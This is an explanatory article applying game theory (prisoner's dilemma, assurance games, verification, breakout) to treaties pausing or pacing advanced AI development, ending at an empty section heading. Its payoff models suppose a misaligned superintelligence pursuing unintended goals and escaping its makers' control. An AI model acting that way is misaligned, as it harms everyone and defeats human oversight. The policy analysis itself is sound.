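# Which AI governance measures are self-enforcing and which require enforcement

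## What does it mean for an agreement to enforce itself?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that the parties keep because of their own incentives and responses to each other, without a court, regulator or other authority to enforce it. The idea comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars of international relations adopted it because states have no government above them. It matters for the governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for much the same reason. Proposals in that field range from common safety standards to a complete halt in development, and many would bind rival companies or states that no single authority controls.

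Driving on the right needs little policing where everyone else does it, because a driver who moves to the left gains nothing and may die. Members of a cartel, by contrast, have a reason to cheat. They agree to hold back output so that the price stays high, and each accepts a quota. But the high price makes every sale beyond the quota especially profitable, so each member is tempted to exceed it and keep quiet. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, a study of why states build lasting international arrangements, gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement, a market-sharing scheme with extensive enforcement provisions and elaborate monitoring.

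### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theorists have names for the four payoffs that a member of a hypothetical two-member cartel can receive. If both members comply with the agreement, each receives the reward (R). If only one complies, it receives the sucker's payoff (S) and the other receives the temptation payoff (T). If both break the agreement, each receives the punishment (P).

| One producer's profit | Rival keeps its quota | Rival exceeds its quota |
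|---|---|---|
| Keeps its quota | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Exceeds its quota | T = 5 | P = 2 |

Each producer does better by exceeding the quota, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival keeps to the quota, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival exceeds it. So both exceed the quota and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both kept to it. Both exceeding the quota is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either producer could get 5 instead of 4 by exceeding the quota.

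Other numbers make other games.

| Game | R | T | S | P | Nash equilibria in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Both keep the convention, or both switch to the other one |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Both comply, or both break |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Both break |
| Deadlock | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Both break |
| Harmony | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Both comply |

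In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, each party does best by matching the others, and a party that abandons the convention on its own is immediately worse off.

In the assurance game, each party prefers restraint if the others restrain themselves, and prefers to race if they race. It is also called the stag hunt, after a parable about hunters who surround a stag. If all hold their places, they eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes, the deserter eats lightly and the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to the rabbit, but one who doubts the others may take the rabbit. With the numbers in the table, a party that thinks its rival will comply with probability p expects a payoff of 4p from complying and 2 + p from breaking, so it complies only if p is above two thirds. If the sucker's payoff, which a party gets for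 complying when its rival doesn't, falls from 0 to −6, the threshold rises to eight ninths. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, held that in a game played only once the order of the payoffs matters and their size does not. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma but not for an assurance game between parties who are unsure of each other, because the size of the loss from misplaced trust determines how much trust they need. Whether the race for AI capability has payoffs like these is disputed.

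A cartel faces a prisoner's dilemma. Each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The game's row differs from the assurance game's only in the temptation payoff, which is 5 instead of 3. That payoff matters a great deal, but in real disputes nobody can look it up. Fearon (1998) complained in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the theory gave no guidance on how to assign such preferences, and that this was so difficult that the exercise often seemed pointless.

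Deadlock and harmony need less attention, but people mistake them for the harder games. In deadlock, the parties prefer mutual defection to mutual restraint, so there is no bargain to enforce. Oye's example was an arms race that both the Soviet Union and the United States preferred to arms control. In harmony, each party would comply even if the others did not, as a convinced free trader opens the home market regardless of foreign tariffs. Keohane distinguished harmony from cooperation for this reason in *After Hegemony*. Oye gave similar advice, borrowed from how medical students learn to try the common diagnosis before the rare one. An analyst who sees conflict should check for deadlock before asking why a shared interest failed, and one who sees compliance should check for harmony before crediting the agreement. The second check is easy to forget, but a company that keeps a promise to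 do what it would have done anyway gives no evidence about whether promises bind.

### Four ways an agreement can hold

Sometimes no one gains by deviating, and the agreement holds as soon as everyone knows its terms. Traffic conventions hold like this.

In an assurance game, a party gains nothing by deviating, provided it is sure the others will comply. Stein's example was the extradition of criminals. From the early nineteenth century, states passed their own laws listing the offences for which they would hand over fugitives. Some accepted informal assurances that other states would do the same. Others wanted treaties, which, on Stein's account, supplied only assurance.

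An agreement can also hold when a party would otherwise gain by deviating, because the other parties would respond in a way that removes the gain. This is called reciprocal enforcement. According to Telser's (1980) *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party to dealings that continue over time stops complying if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. In the cartel, exceeding the quota brings in an extra 1 today, but if the rival then abandons its own quota, the cheater loses 2 in every later round. In a later chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) explained that no third party decides whether a breach has happened or whether it was deliberate, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement.

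Finally, some agreements need external enforcement, which is punishment or compulsion by an authority over the parties. Stein recounts that political theorists have explained the state itself this way. Each citizen would rather enjoy public goods without paying for them, but consents to compulsion on the understanding that everyone else faces it too. Cartels usually can't rely on such an authority, since governments step in to break up collusion among producers, so a cartel fails unless its members police each other.

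Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing if it holds in any of these ways except the last. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who studied unwritten bargains between firms and employees, followed Robert Aumann in treating the equilibrium points of a game as self-enforcing agreements. In a repeated game, those points include bargains that survive only because a breach would bring retaliation. Stein used the phrase more narrowly, as he noted in a footnote directed at Telser. He called an arrangement self-enforcing only if defecting immediately harms the defector without anyone having to respond. Writers on policy often have this narrower meaning in mind too, because they want to know whether anyone will have to police the agreement.

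Disagreements about whether an agreement is self-enforcing are partly about words. One analyst might call a pause in AI development self-enforcing because each side would resume work if it caught the other cheating. A critic might deny this because each side would profit from cheating. Both may be right about the facts. Even careful writers switch between the two meanings. On a single page, Fearon describes bargaining as a choice among several self-enforcing agreements, which fits the wide sense, and then says that very few international agreements are largely self-enforcing, giving air traffic guidelines as an example of those that are, which fits the narrow sense. The wide sense causes less confusion if reciprocal enforcement keeps its own name, because agreements enforced that way, unlike traffic conventions, depend on detection and on somebody's willingness to retaliate.

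### Seeing a breach and answering it

Verification is checking whether a party keeps its commitments. It reveals cheating but does not punish it, and how much it achieves alone depends on the game. In the assurance game above, it can be enough. A party that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of complying will break the agreement, but it will comply if inspections raise that estimate to 90%. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspection changes nothing unless detected cheating has consequences. A producer that is certain its rival is complying still gets 4 from complying and 5 from cheating, so it cheats.

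Suppose an outside regulator joins the cartel example and imposes a fine of 3 on any producer it catches over quota, and let q be the chance of catching one. The expected fine is 3q. If its rival complies, a producer gets 4 by complying and 5 − 3q by breaking the quota, so it prefers to comply once q passes one third. If its rival breaks the quota, it gets 0 by complying and 2 − 3q by breaking it too, so it prefers to comply only once q passes two thirds. A detection rate between one third and two thirds therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the producers still have to trust each other. Above two thirds, each complies whatever the other does. The fine and the chance of detection must both be above zero for the regulator to have any effect.

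### Coordination and collaboration

Stein used these differences to explain why some agreements need more formal institutions than others. He distinguished dilemmas of common aversions, where the parties want to avoid some outcome such as a collision, from dilemmas of common interests, where they want an outcome that each is tempted to undermine. Parties can resolve a dilemma of common aversions through coordination, which needs only a convention. One of his examples is international air traffic control, where flight control centres must have enough English speakers on duty for pilots who do not know the local language, though a French pilot who never leaves French airspace can get by on French. A dilemma of common interests requires collaboration, which is more formal because the parties must define cheating, make it observable and set procedures for monitoring. Stein's examples include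 the coffee quotas and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Breaches also differ between the two settings. A party that leaves a coordination arrangement does so openly, accepting some loss to push the others towards terms it prefers, so an inspectorate is of little use. A party that cheats on a collaboration arrangement hides the breach, and a published convention does little to prevent that.

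Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued against colleagues who treated the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He compared it with a model of coordination, varying the number of options, rounds and players and the distribution of power among the players. He found that the solutions to the two problems have different consequences for how far states build formal institutions, how stable and adaptable those institutions are, and what part a dominant state plays in them. He offered the coordination model as a supplement to the prisoner's dilemma.

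Fearon thought the distinction too neat. Nearly every treaty could take many forms, and the parties rank those forms differently, so they must bargain over terms before there is anything to enforce. Suppose one technical standard gives two parties 3 and 2, its rival gives them 2 and 3, and both get nothing if they fail to match. Neither would leave a standard once both had adopted it, but they may argue for years about which to adopt. Once the terms are settled, most agreements still leave some incentive to renege, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon added that when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, retaliation becomes a stronger deterrent, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms. His objection seems right for whole treaties. It applies less to single commitments, since one treaty can contain both a reporting format that nobody would gain by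 ignoring and a numerical limit that everyone would like to exceed.

### Three questions for any measure

Proposals to govern advanced AI contain commitments of both kinds. Shared safety standards are common rules for testing models and reporting on them. Voluntary commitments are public promises by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, to take safety measures that no law requires. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development without stopping it. A compute cap limits the computing power, or compute (chips, data centres and electricity), that a developer may use to train a model or hold in one place. Engineers measure the amount of training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A pause is an agreed halt to capability advances, during which safety research may continue.

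Three questions sort them:

1. Does a party gain by breaking the measure while the others comply?
2. Would the others see the breach in time?
3. Who would answer it, and would answering pay them?

The question about gain compares T with R, and it must be answered separately for each party. Stein noted mixed cases in which some parties are tempted to defect whatever the others do, while the rest would comply if reassured. An agreement between them will probably restrain the tempted parties and give guarantees to the others. If no party is tempted, the agreement needs to provide at most reassurance.

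How soon a breach is discovered matters. In the cartel, a cheater whose breach stays hidden for three rounds earns 3 before losing anything. An AI developer or a state might attempt a breakout, a secret or open advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. The others then have a response window, the time in which they can still respond before the advance becomes decisive. The prospect of discovery doesn't deter a breakout if discovery would come after that window closes.

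Finally, the threat of retaliation must be believable. A producer that finds its rival over quota can raise its own payoff from 0 to 2 by abandoning its quota, so the cheater should expect it to do so. If retaliating instead left the injured producer with −1, it would do better to tolerate the breach, and a rival that knew the payoffs could cheat without fearing retaliation. Parties in that position need another response that they would choose to carry out, or an outside authority with the power and a reason to act.

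## Is the race for AI capability a coordination game?

An agreement needs retaliation or an outside authority only if one party would gain by breaking it while the others keep it. Many writers on AI assume that a party would gain this way, and treat the race for AI capability as a prisoner's dilemma. Others think it is an assurance game, in which each side races only because it expects the other to. The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all human intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would greatly outperform people at nearly all of it.

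### The arms-race argument and its critics

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of the race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8, its only rival has 0.6, and the rival takes no precautions. The leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win, which leaves a little over an 80% chance of disaster. If it regards defeat as no better than disaster, it will accept that risk.

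In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out of a treaty and would fear that the other was about to. He did not separate the temptation from the fear, but they call for different remedies. The temptation creates a prisoner's dilemma, while the fear alone is enough to start a race in an assurance game.

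In 2026 Hunter Ash, another defender of racing, argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is not a precedent for AGI. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. But people who fear AGI think that building it is equivalent to using it, so a state that has held back from building it has no way to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

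Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, disputed the comparison with arms races in a 2023 essay for Time. She argued that someone can always win a classic arms race, at least in theory, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint and would be less careful. Whether sprinting makes sense, Grace wrote, depends on factors such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond.

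Grace (2026) returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* because people kept replying that the companies obviously are racing. She answered that chess champions may play chess as hard as they like, but they are not in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. People can race even when racing does not serve them. The companies' behaviour also can't show which game they are in, because everyone racing is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

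### A model with one decision

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, responds to Aschenbrenner and Ash with a short algebraic model of this dispute. Each of two parties decides once whether to build ASI or to pause, although real development proceeds in many steps. If neither builds, each gets 0. If one builds and keeps control of the system, it receives W, the value of winning, and the other party receives L, which is negative. With probability p, the builder's system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The builder then loses control and both parties get D, the payoff from catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

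| One party's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | R = 0 | S = (1 − p)L + pD |
| Builds | T = (1 − p)W + pD | P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD |

The paper assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, so L = −W and P reduces to pD. If its rival builds, a party does better by building too, because the chance of catastrophe is the same either way and building gives it an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat.

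If the rival pauses, a party that builds gets W with probability 1 − p and D with probability p. This is worse than the 0 it would get by pausing if p|D| is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

p > p\* = W / (W + |D|).

The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S below p\*, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and R > T > P > S above it, as in an assurance game. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, p\* is 50%, which is where Ash's figure comes from. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad, p\* is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, which the author finds plausible because the loss could include human extinction, p\* is 1%.

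The formula doesn't include L, how bad a party thinks losing the race would be, because a party can't lose to a rival that has paused. Fear of losing, however strong, therefore never turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The post makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma if each state pays 1 to build and can take 2 from a rival that has none. Firing them is different when both sides can retaliate, because each state does better by matching what its rival does. In the post's example, a state gets −2 for striking and 0 for refraining if its rival refrains, but −4 for striking and −5 for refraining if its rival is about to strike. The author thinks building ASI resembles firing the weapons, since the act itself may destroy whoever does it.

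The author concludes from this that a treaty against building ASI would, strictly speaking, need no enforcement if p is above p\*, because neither side wants to break the treaty once it is sure the other will comply. The hard part is verifying compliance and assuring each side of it. The author claims only that such a treaty is feasible in game theory, and leaves out politics and personalities.

### How sure is sure enough?

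The post does not work out how much confidence "sure" requires. The figures in the next table are a new calculation from its payoffs and do not come from the post. Let q be the probability that a party gives to its rival's pausing. Pausing then has an expected payoff of (1 − q)S, and building has one of qT + (1 − q)P. With L = −W, pausing is better when

q > (1 − p)W / (p|D|).

The table takes W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so the crossover is at 10%.

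| Chance of losing control (p) | R | T | S | P | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | None is enough |
| 12% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.96 | −1.08 | 81% |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | −4.00 | −5.00 | −4.50 | 11% |

Just above the crossover, the game is classified differently, but the parties' behaviour hardly changes. A party that puts the risk at 12% should still build if it thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will. A party that thinks its rival is equally likely to build or pause should pause only if p is above about 18%.

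Fear of losing also raises the confidence a government needs before it pauses, although it doesn't affect the crossover. If a government thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, so that L is also −9, then at p = 20% it needs 80% confidence instead of 44%. Penalties help even where they aren't strictly necessary. If building carries an expected penalty of 0.34, about a third of the value of winning, the confidence needed at p = 12% falls from 81% to 50%. The post's conclusion holds for parties that are certain of each other, but rival states seldom are, and penalties can make up for some of the missing trust.

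This also tempers a more hopeful argument about verification. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, rivals may attack before the project is finished, the builder may lose control of something stronger than any army, and even a successful project would concentrate so much power at home that liberal democracy might not survive. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint, and that because mutual racing is so much worse, verification "could be far from perfect" and still sustain cooperation.

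Imperfect inspection may not be good enough even when mutual restraint is much better for both parties than mutual racing. At p = 12% in the table, the difference is 1.08, more than the whole value of winning, yet a party needs to be 81% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. That threshold depends on how much a party loses by misjudging its rival, which is 0.88 if it wrongly trusts the rival and doesn't build, but only 0.20 if it wrongly distrusts the rival and builds. Imperfect inspection is good enough only if building alone is clearly worse than mutual restraint, which requires a risk well above the crossover.

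Katzke and Futerman give an example in which distrust alone produces a race. The United States is about to build an ASI and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. It therefore builds, because it prefers a 10% risk of the worst outcome to a 20% risk. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%.

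### Whose estimate of the danger?

All of this assumes that both governments see the same danger and agree on the payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, acknowledge that this is a simplification in their own model.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that two countries share one assessment of the benefits and risks, and lists differing perceptions among its model's limitations. Suppose one government puts p at 20% and the other at 5%, with the payoffs in the table. The second gains 0.50 by building while the first pauses, so it builds. The first expects this and builds too, despite its fears. A treaty between them holds only if the more optimistic government faces an expected penalty of more than 0.50 for building. Whether a treaty needs penalties therefore depends on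 the lower estimate.

Even if two governments are both worried, each needs to know that the other is too. At p = 12%, neither can tolerate more than about a 19% chance that the other will build, whether out of optimism or mistrust. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that restraint requires both common knowledge of the risks and verification.

States act on the danger they perceive, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, argues that perceived danger is rising. It cites expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The LessWrong author points to two company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. But neither polls nor executives'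 estimates show what the government officials who would sign a treaty believe.

The value of winning is just as uncertain. A reader of the post objected that a leader might expect ASI to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who values victory as highly as they fear catastrophe has a crossover of 50%. Grace noted that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care far more than the public about which company wins. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay that calls the race a permanent prisoner's dilemma, argues that the prize need not be real as long as the people deciding whether to build believe in it. The essay concedes that the game moves towards a stag hunt if those people come to expect that they would lose control by racing.

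If p is very low, there may be nothing to negotiate. Suppose the loser shares some of the benefits, so that losing is only half as bad as winning is good (L = −0.5). Then if p is below about 2.7%, both parties prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is called deadlock. If p is between 2.7% and 10%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The post uses the same p, the chance of losing control, for a lone builder as for two builders in a race, yet a party that cheats on a paused rival might have time to be careful. Suppose the chance is 12% in a race but 8% for a lone builder. The lone builder's payoff rises from −0.20 to 0.20, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A cheat who must hurry to avoid discovery would not have this advantage. An analysis of a treaty should therefore use the risk that a cheat would run, which may be lower than the risk of an open race.

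### If someone is going to build it anyway

In the LessWrong model, mutual restraint means that nobody builds ASI. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each decides whether to proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting precautions. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore changes a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If this change is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they call it a coordination game, and it has the payoffs of an assurance game.

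Here the loser's payoff affects which game the countries are playing, because a careful country can still come second, which is impossible if its rival has stopped. With A = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 1.2, if the country that comes second gets 5, accelerating gains a country 1.0 and costs it 1.2, so neither of two careful countries has a reason to accelerate. If the country that comes second gets only 2, the gain rises to 1.6 and both are tempted to accelerate. Fear of losing can therefore undermine an agreement to go slowly or keep common safety standards, although in the LessWrong model it cannot tempt a country to break a complete pause.

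Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes more pessimistically that a larger potential catastrophe does not slow the race to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would harm the first and second mover alike, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. A larger catastrophe also widens what Tan calls the suicide region, the conditions in which players deploy even though the expected result is negative. In the right-hand column of the LessWrong model, pD cancels out in the same way because it is part of both payoffs.

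Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND model to a difference in starting points. Abraham and colleagues consider players who can still choose whether to race, while Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given. This amounts to setting q to zero in the confidence calculation, and both kinds of game then lead to racing. The result shows that warnings about catastrophe will not restrain a party that is certain its rival will race, but it doesn't show that a lone builder would gain if its rival had really stopped. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a government that assumes its rival will race may help cause it to do so.

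One side may also be ahead of the other. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state has a lead and each chooses between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which is safe but slows it down. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it little and are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, they face an assurance game. In some other cases, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Assuring the laggard that the leader will pause would not stop it from racing. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes more feasible when the winner's advantage is smaller or when it is less certain that ASI is possible at all.

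The case for pausing is stronger if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong author rules this out by assuming that the first ASI can defeat or prevent any later one, but noted in reply to a reader that if a loser's misaligned system could cause a catastrophe too, the game could become harmony, in which each party pauses even if the other builds. If each system has an independent 12% chance of failing, and either failure is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe when both build rises to about 23%, and the payoff from joining the race falls from −1.08 to −2.03. Pausing while the rival builds still yields −1.96, so a party that previously needed 81% confidence that its rival would pause now needs none. This argument doesn't hold for anyone who expects the first ASI to give its owner complete dominance, since that owner could stop the second system before it did any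 harm.

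## Where does the coordination view fail for capability races?

According to the coordination view, rivals in a capability race would hold back if each were sure the others would. The one-decision model supports this view when the danger is great enough. But real development takes years, earns money along the way and involves more than two developers, none of whom knows where the danger begins. Each of these can give a party a reason to break an agreement it would keep in the one-decision model. Parties that all want restraint can also disagree about its terms.

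### Retaliation needs a future

Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each follows a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: it complies until the other cheats, and never complies again after that. Each party values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A party that always complies receives R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A party that cheats receives T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

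R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose that in each round, cheating on a rival who complies yields T = 5, mutual compliance yields R = 3 and mutual cheating yields P = 1. A discount factor of 0.5 is then enough to sustain compliance. At 0.9, complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating yields 5 immediately and 9 from all later rounds, for a total of 14.

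The threat works only if there are later rounds. Suppose that cheating wins the race half the time, which ends the game and gives the winner a prize worth 50 in total. Otherwise it fails and brings the usual 14. Cheating is now worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 14 = 32, which is more than the 30 from complying. Greater patience doesn't restore cooperation if the benefits of winning last. A prize of 50 at δ = 0.9 is equivalent to 5 in every round forever. At δ = 0.99 the same stream is worth 500, so cheating is worth 302 and complying 300.

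In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development doesn't meet the conditions of the theorems that show how repetition sustains cooperation. Those theorems assume patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. The lack of endless repetition seems the most serious problem, because a party that has lost for good can't retaliate, while better inspection can partly make up for actions that are hard to observe.

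Verification can fix this failure if it works fast enough. In the example, cheating is better than complying only if its chance of winning outright is above four ninths, or about 44%. If inspectors expose half of the otherwise successful breakouts in time for the other side to stop them, that chance falls from 50% to 25%, and the value of cheating falls from 32 to 23. But the time available to respond may shrink as AI speeds up research. The risk that the winner causes a catastrophe also makes cheating less attractive. If that risk is 1% and the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as the prize is good, the value of winning falls from 50 to 45, and the value of cheating falls from 32 to 29.5, just below the value of complying.

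In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI can arrive in any round and end the game. If it does not arrive, both countries collect a return on their progress so far. Suppose each country earns 1 a round while both are careful and 0.8 while both accelerate, and a country accelerating alone earns 1.2. Accelerating alone also improves a country's prospects by 1.6 if AGI arrives in that round. Any AGI that comes from acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.5. Once either country accelerates alone, both accelerate in every later round.

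With these illustrative numbers, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheats can expect to gain 0.34 and lose 2.12. If the chance is 50%, it can expect to gain 0.90 and lose only 0.60. The agreement fails once the chance passes about 37%, even though neither country's preferences have changed. If both countries knew which round was the last, the agreement would fail from the start. Neither could be punished for cheating in the last round, so both would cheat in it. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore helps sustain an agreement.

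### Small steps that pay

A state that has almost built a nuclear weapon has gained little from its spending. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft on technology races, contrast this with AI research, which brings immediate benefits in fields from defence to marking homework. An AI developer therefore faces a long series of decisions, most of them about whether to take a profitable step that looks safe.

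The repeated model shows how this can undo an assurance game. Suppose accelerating improves a country's prospects by 1.6, as before, but now also brings it a loss of 10 when AGI arrives. If AGI were one decision away, neither country would accelerate against a careful rival, since it would lose 8.4 overall. But suppose AGI has only a 1% chance of arriving in each round, and each country must choose one pace and keep to it. Each can then expect 99 rounds of ordinary business before AGI arrives. If accelerating alone earns a country an extra 0.1 in each of those rounds, it gains 9.9, which is more than 8.4, so it accelerates, and so does its rival. Competition may then wipe out the extra earnings of both, but each still loses 10 when AGI arrives.

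Small steps also make retaliation less credible. A party that abandons an agreement with R = 3 and P = 1 loses 2 every round. If its rival's latest breach lowers its payoff by only 0.1 a round, it does better to let the breach pass, and the same applies to the next one. The rival can take twenty such steps before abandoning the agreement becomes worthwhile. The best reply is to limit the running total of breaches instead of judging each one separately, and to prepare responses small enough that the injured party would carry them out.

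Interim targets may help too. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six had ten rounds to collect enough money to avert a simulated disaster. Some groups also had to reach an intermediate target by the halfway point. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. Their contributions rose towards the intermediate target, fell sharply and then rose again.

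Verification helps here by adding up steps that look harmless individually. But it can't make a step unprofitable, and an inspector can confirm that a developer took a step without learning whether it was safe.

### An unknown threshold

Fear of a catastrophe can hold an agreement together without retaliation, provided that everyone knows what would trigger it. Cutting emissions is normally a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by leaving the work to others. A known threshold for catastrophe turns it into a coordination game, because a country whose shortfall would cause the disaster has a strong incentive to do its share. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. A known threshold made collective action to avoid the catastrophe virtually certain, even when players did not know how much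 damage it would do. But when they did not know where the threshold lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

The same researchers then varied how much the players knew. Theory predicted that groups would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports strong support for this prediction. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe the design, groups of ten played a single round. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and a separate endowment of €20, and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount,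 neither of which was binding. Ten groups played each version of the threshold.

| Threshold (chips) | Value to a buyer of one more chip within the range | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150, known | n/a | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The middle column, a new calculation from the game's payoffs, shows why the results changed so abruptly. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players each buy 15 chips, the tenth can prevent the catastrophe by spending €6. It gets €0.75 of that back and avoids losing €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, while an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip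 is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so every player would like the others to buy it. Buying an expensive chip benefits the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Some groups succeeded in the version with a range narrower than that, and none did in the next version, where the range was wider.

Forecasts of the threshold might improve partway through, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether warnings help groups cooperate. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, a catastrophe took 90% of whatever its members had left. The threshold was either a known $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the groups facing the random threshold unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay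 between $108 and $132. The warning with the wider range did not restore cooperation. The one with the narrower range increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably.

The mechanism doesn't depend on the players being students rather than governments, on the sums being small, or on players paying into a fund, whereas an AI developer gives up an advantage. For AI it isn't even clear which quantity to measure: training compute, test scores, or the share of research that AI systems do unaided. A developer that would never knowingly take the fatal step can still think its next step is very unlikely to be fatal.

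The best reply is that an uncertain threshold is better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing no threshold. Governments could also agree on a limit well short of the likely danger and treat it as the threshold. Crossing that limit would not cause a catastrophe, however, so the other parties would have to penalize whoever crossed it. Verification can't resolve the uncertainty, because inspectors can find out how far each developer has gone but can't determine where the danger begins. Only research on the danger itself can narrow the range of possible thresholds.

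### More competitors

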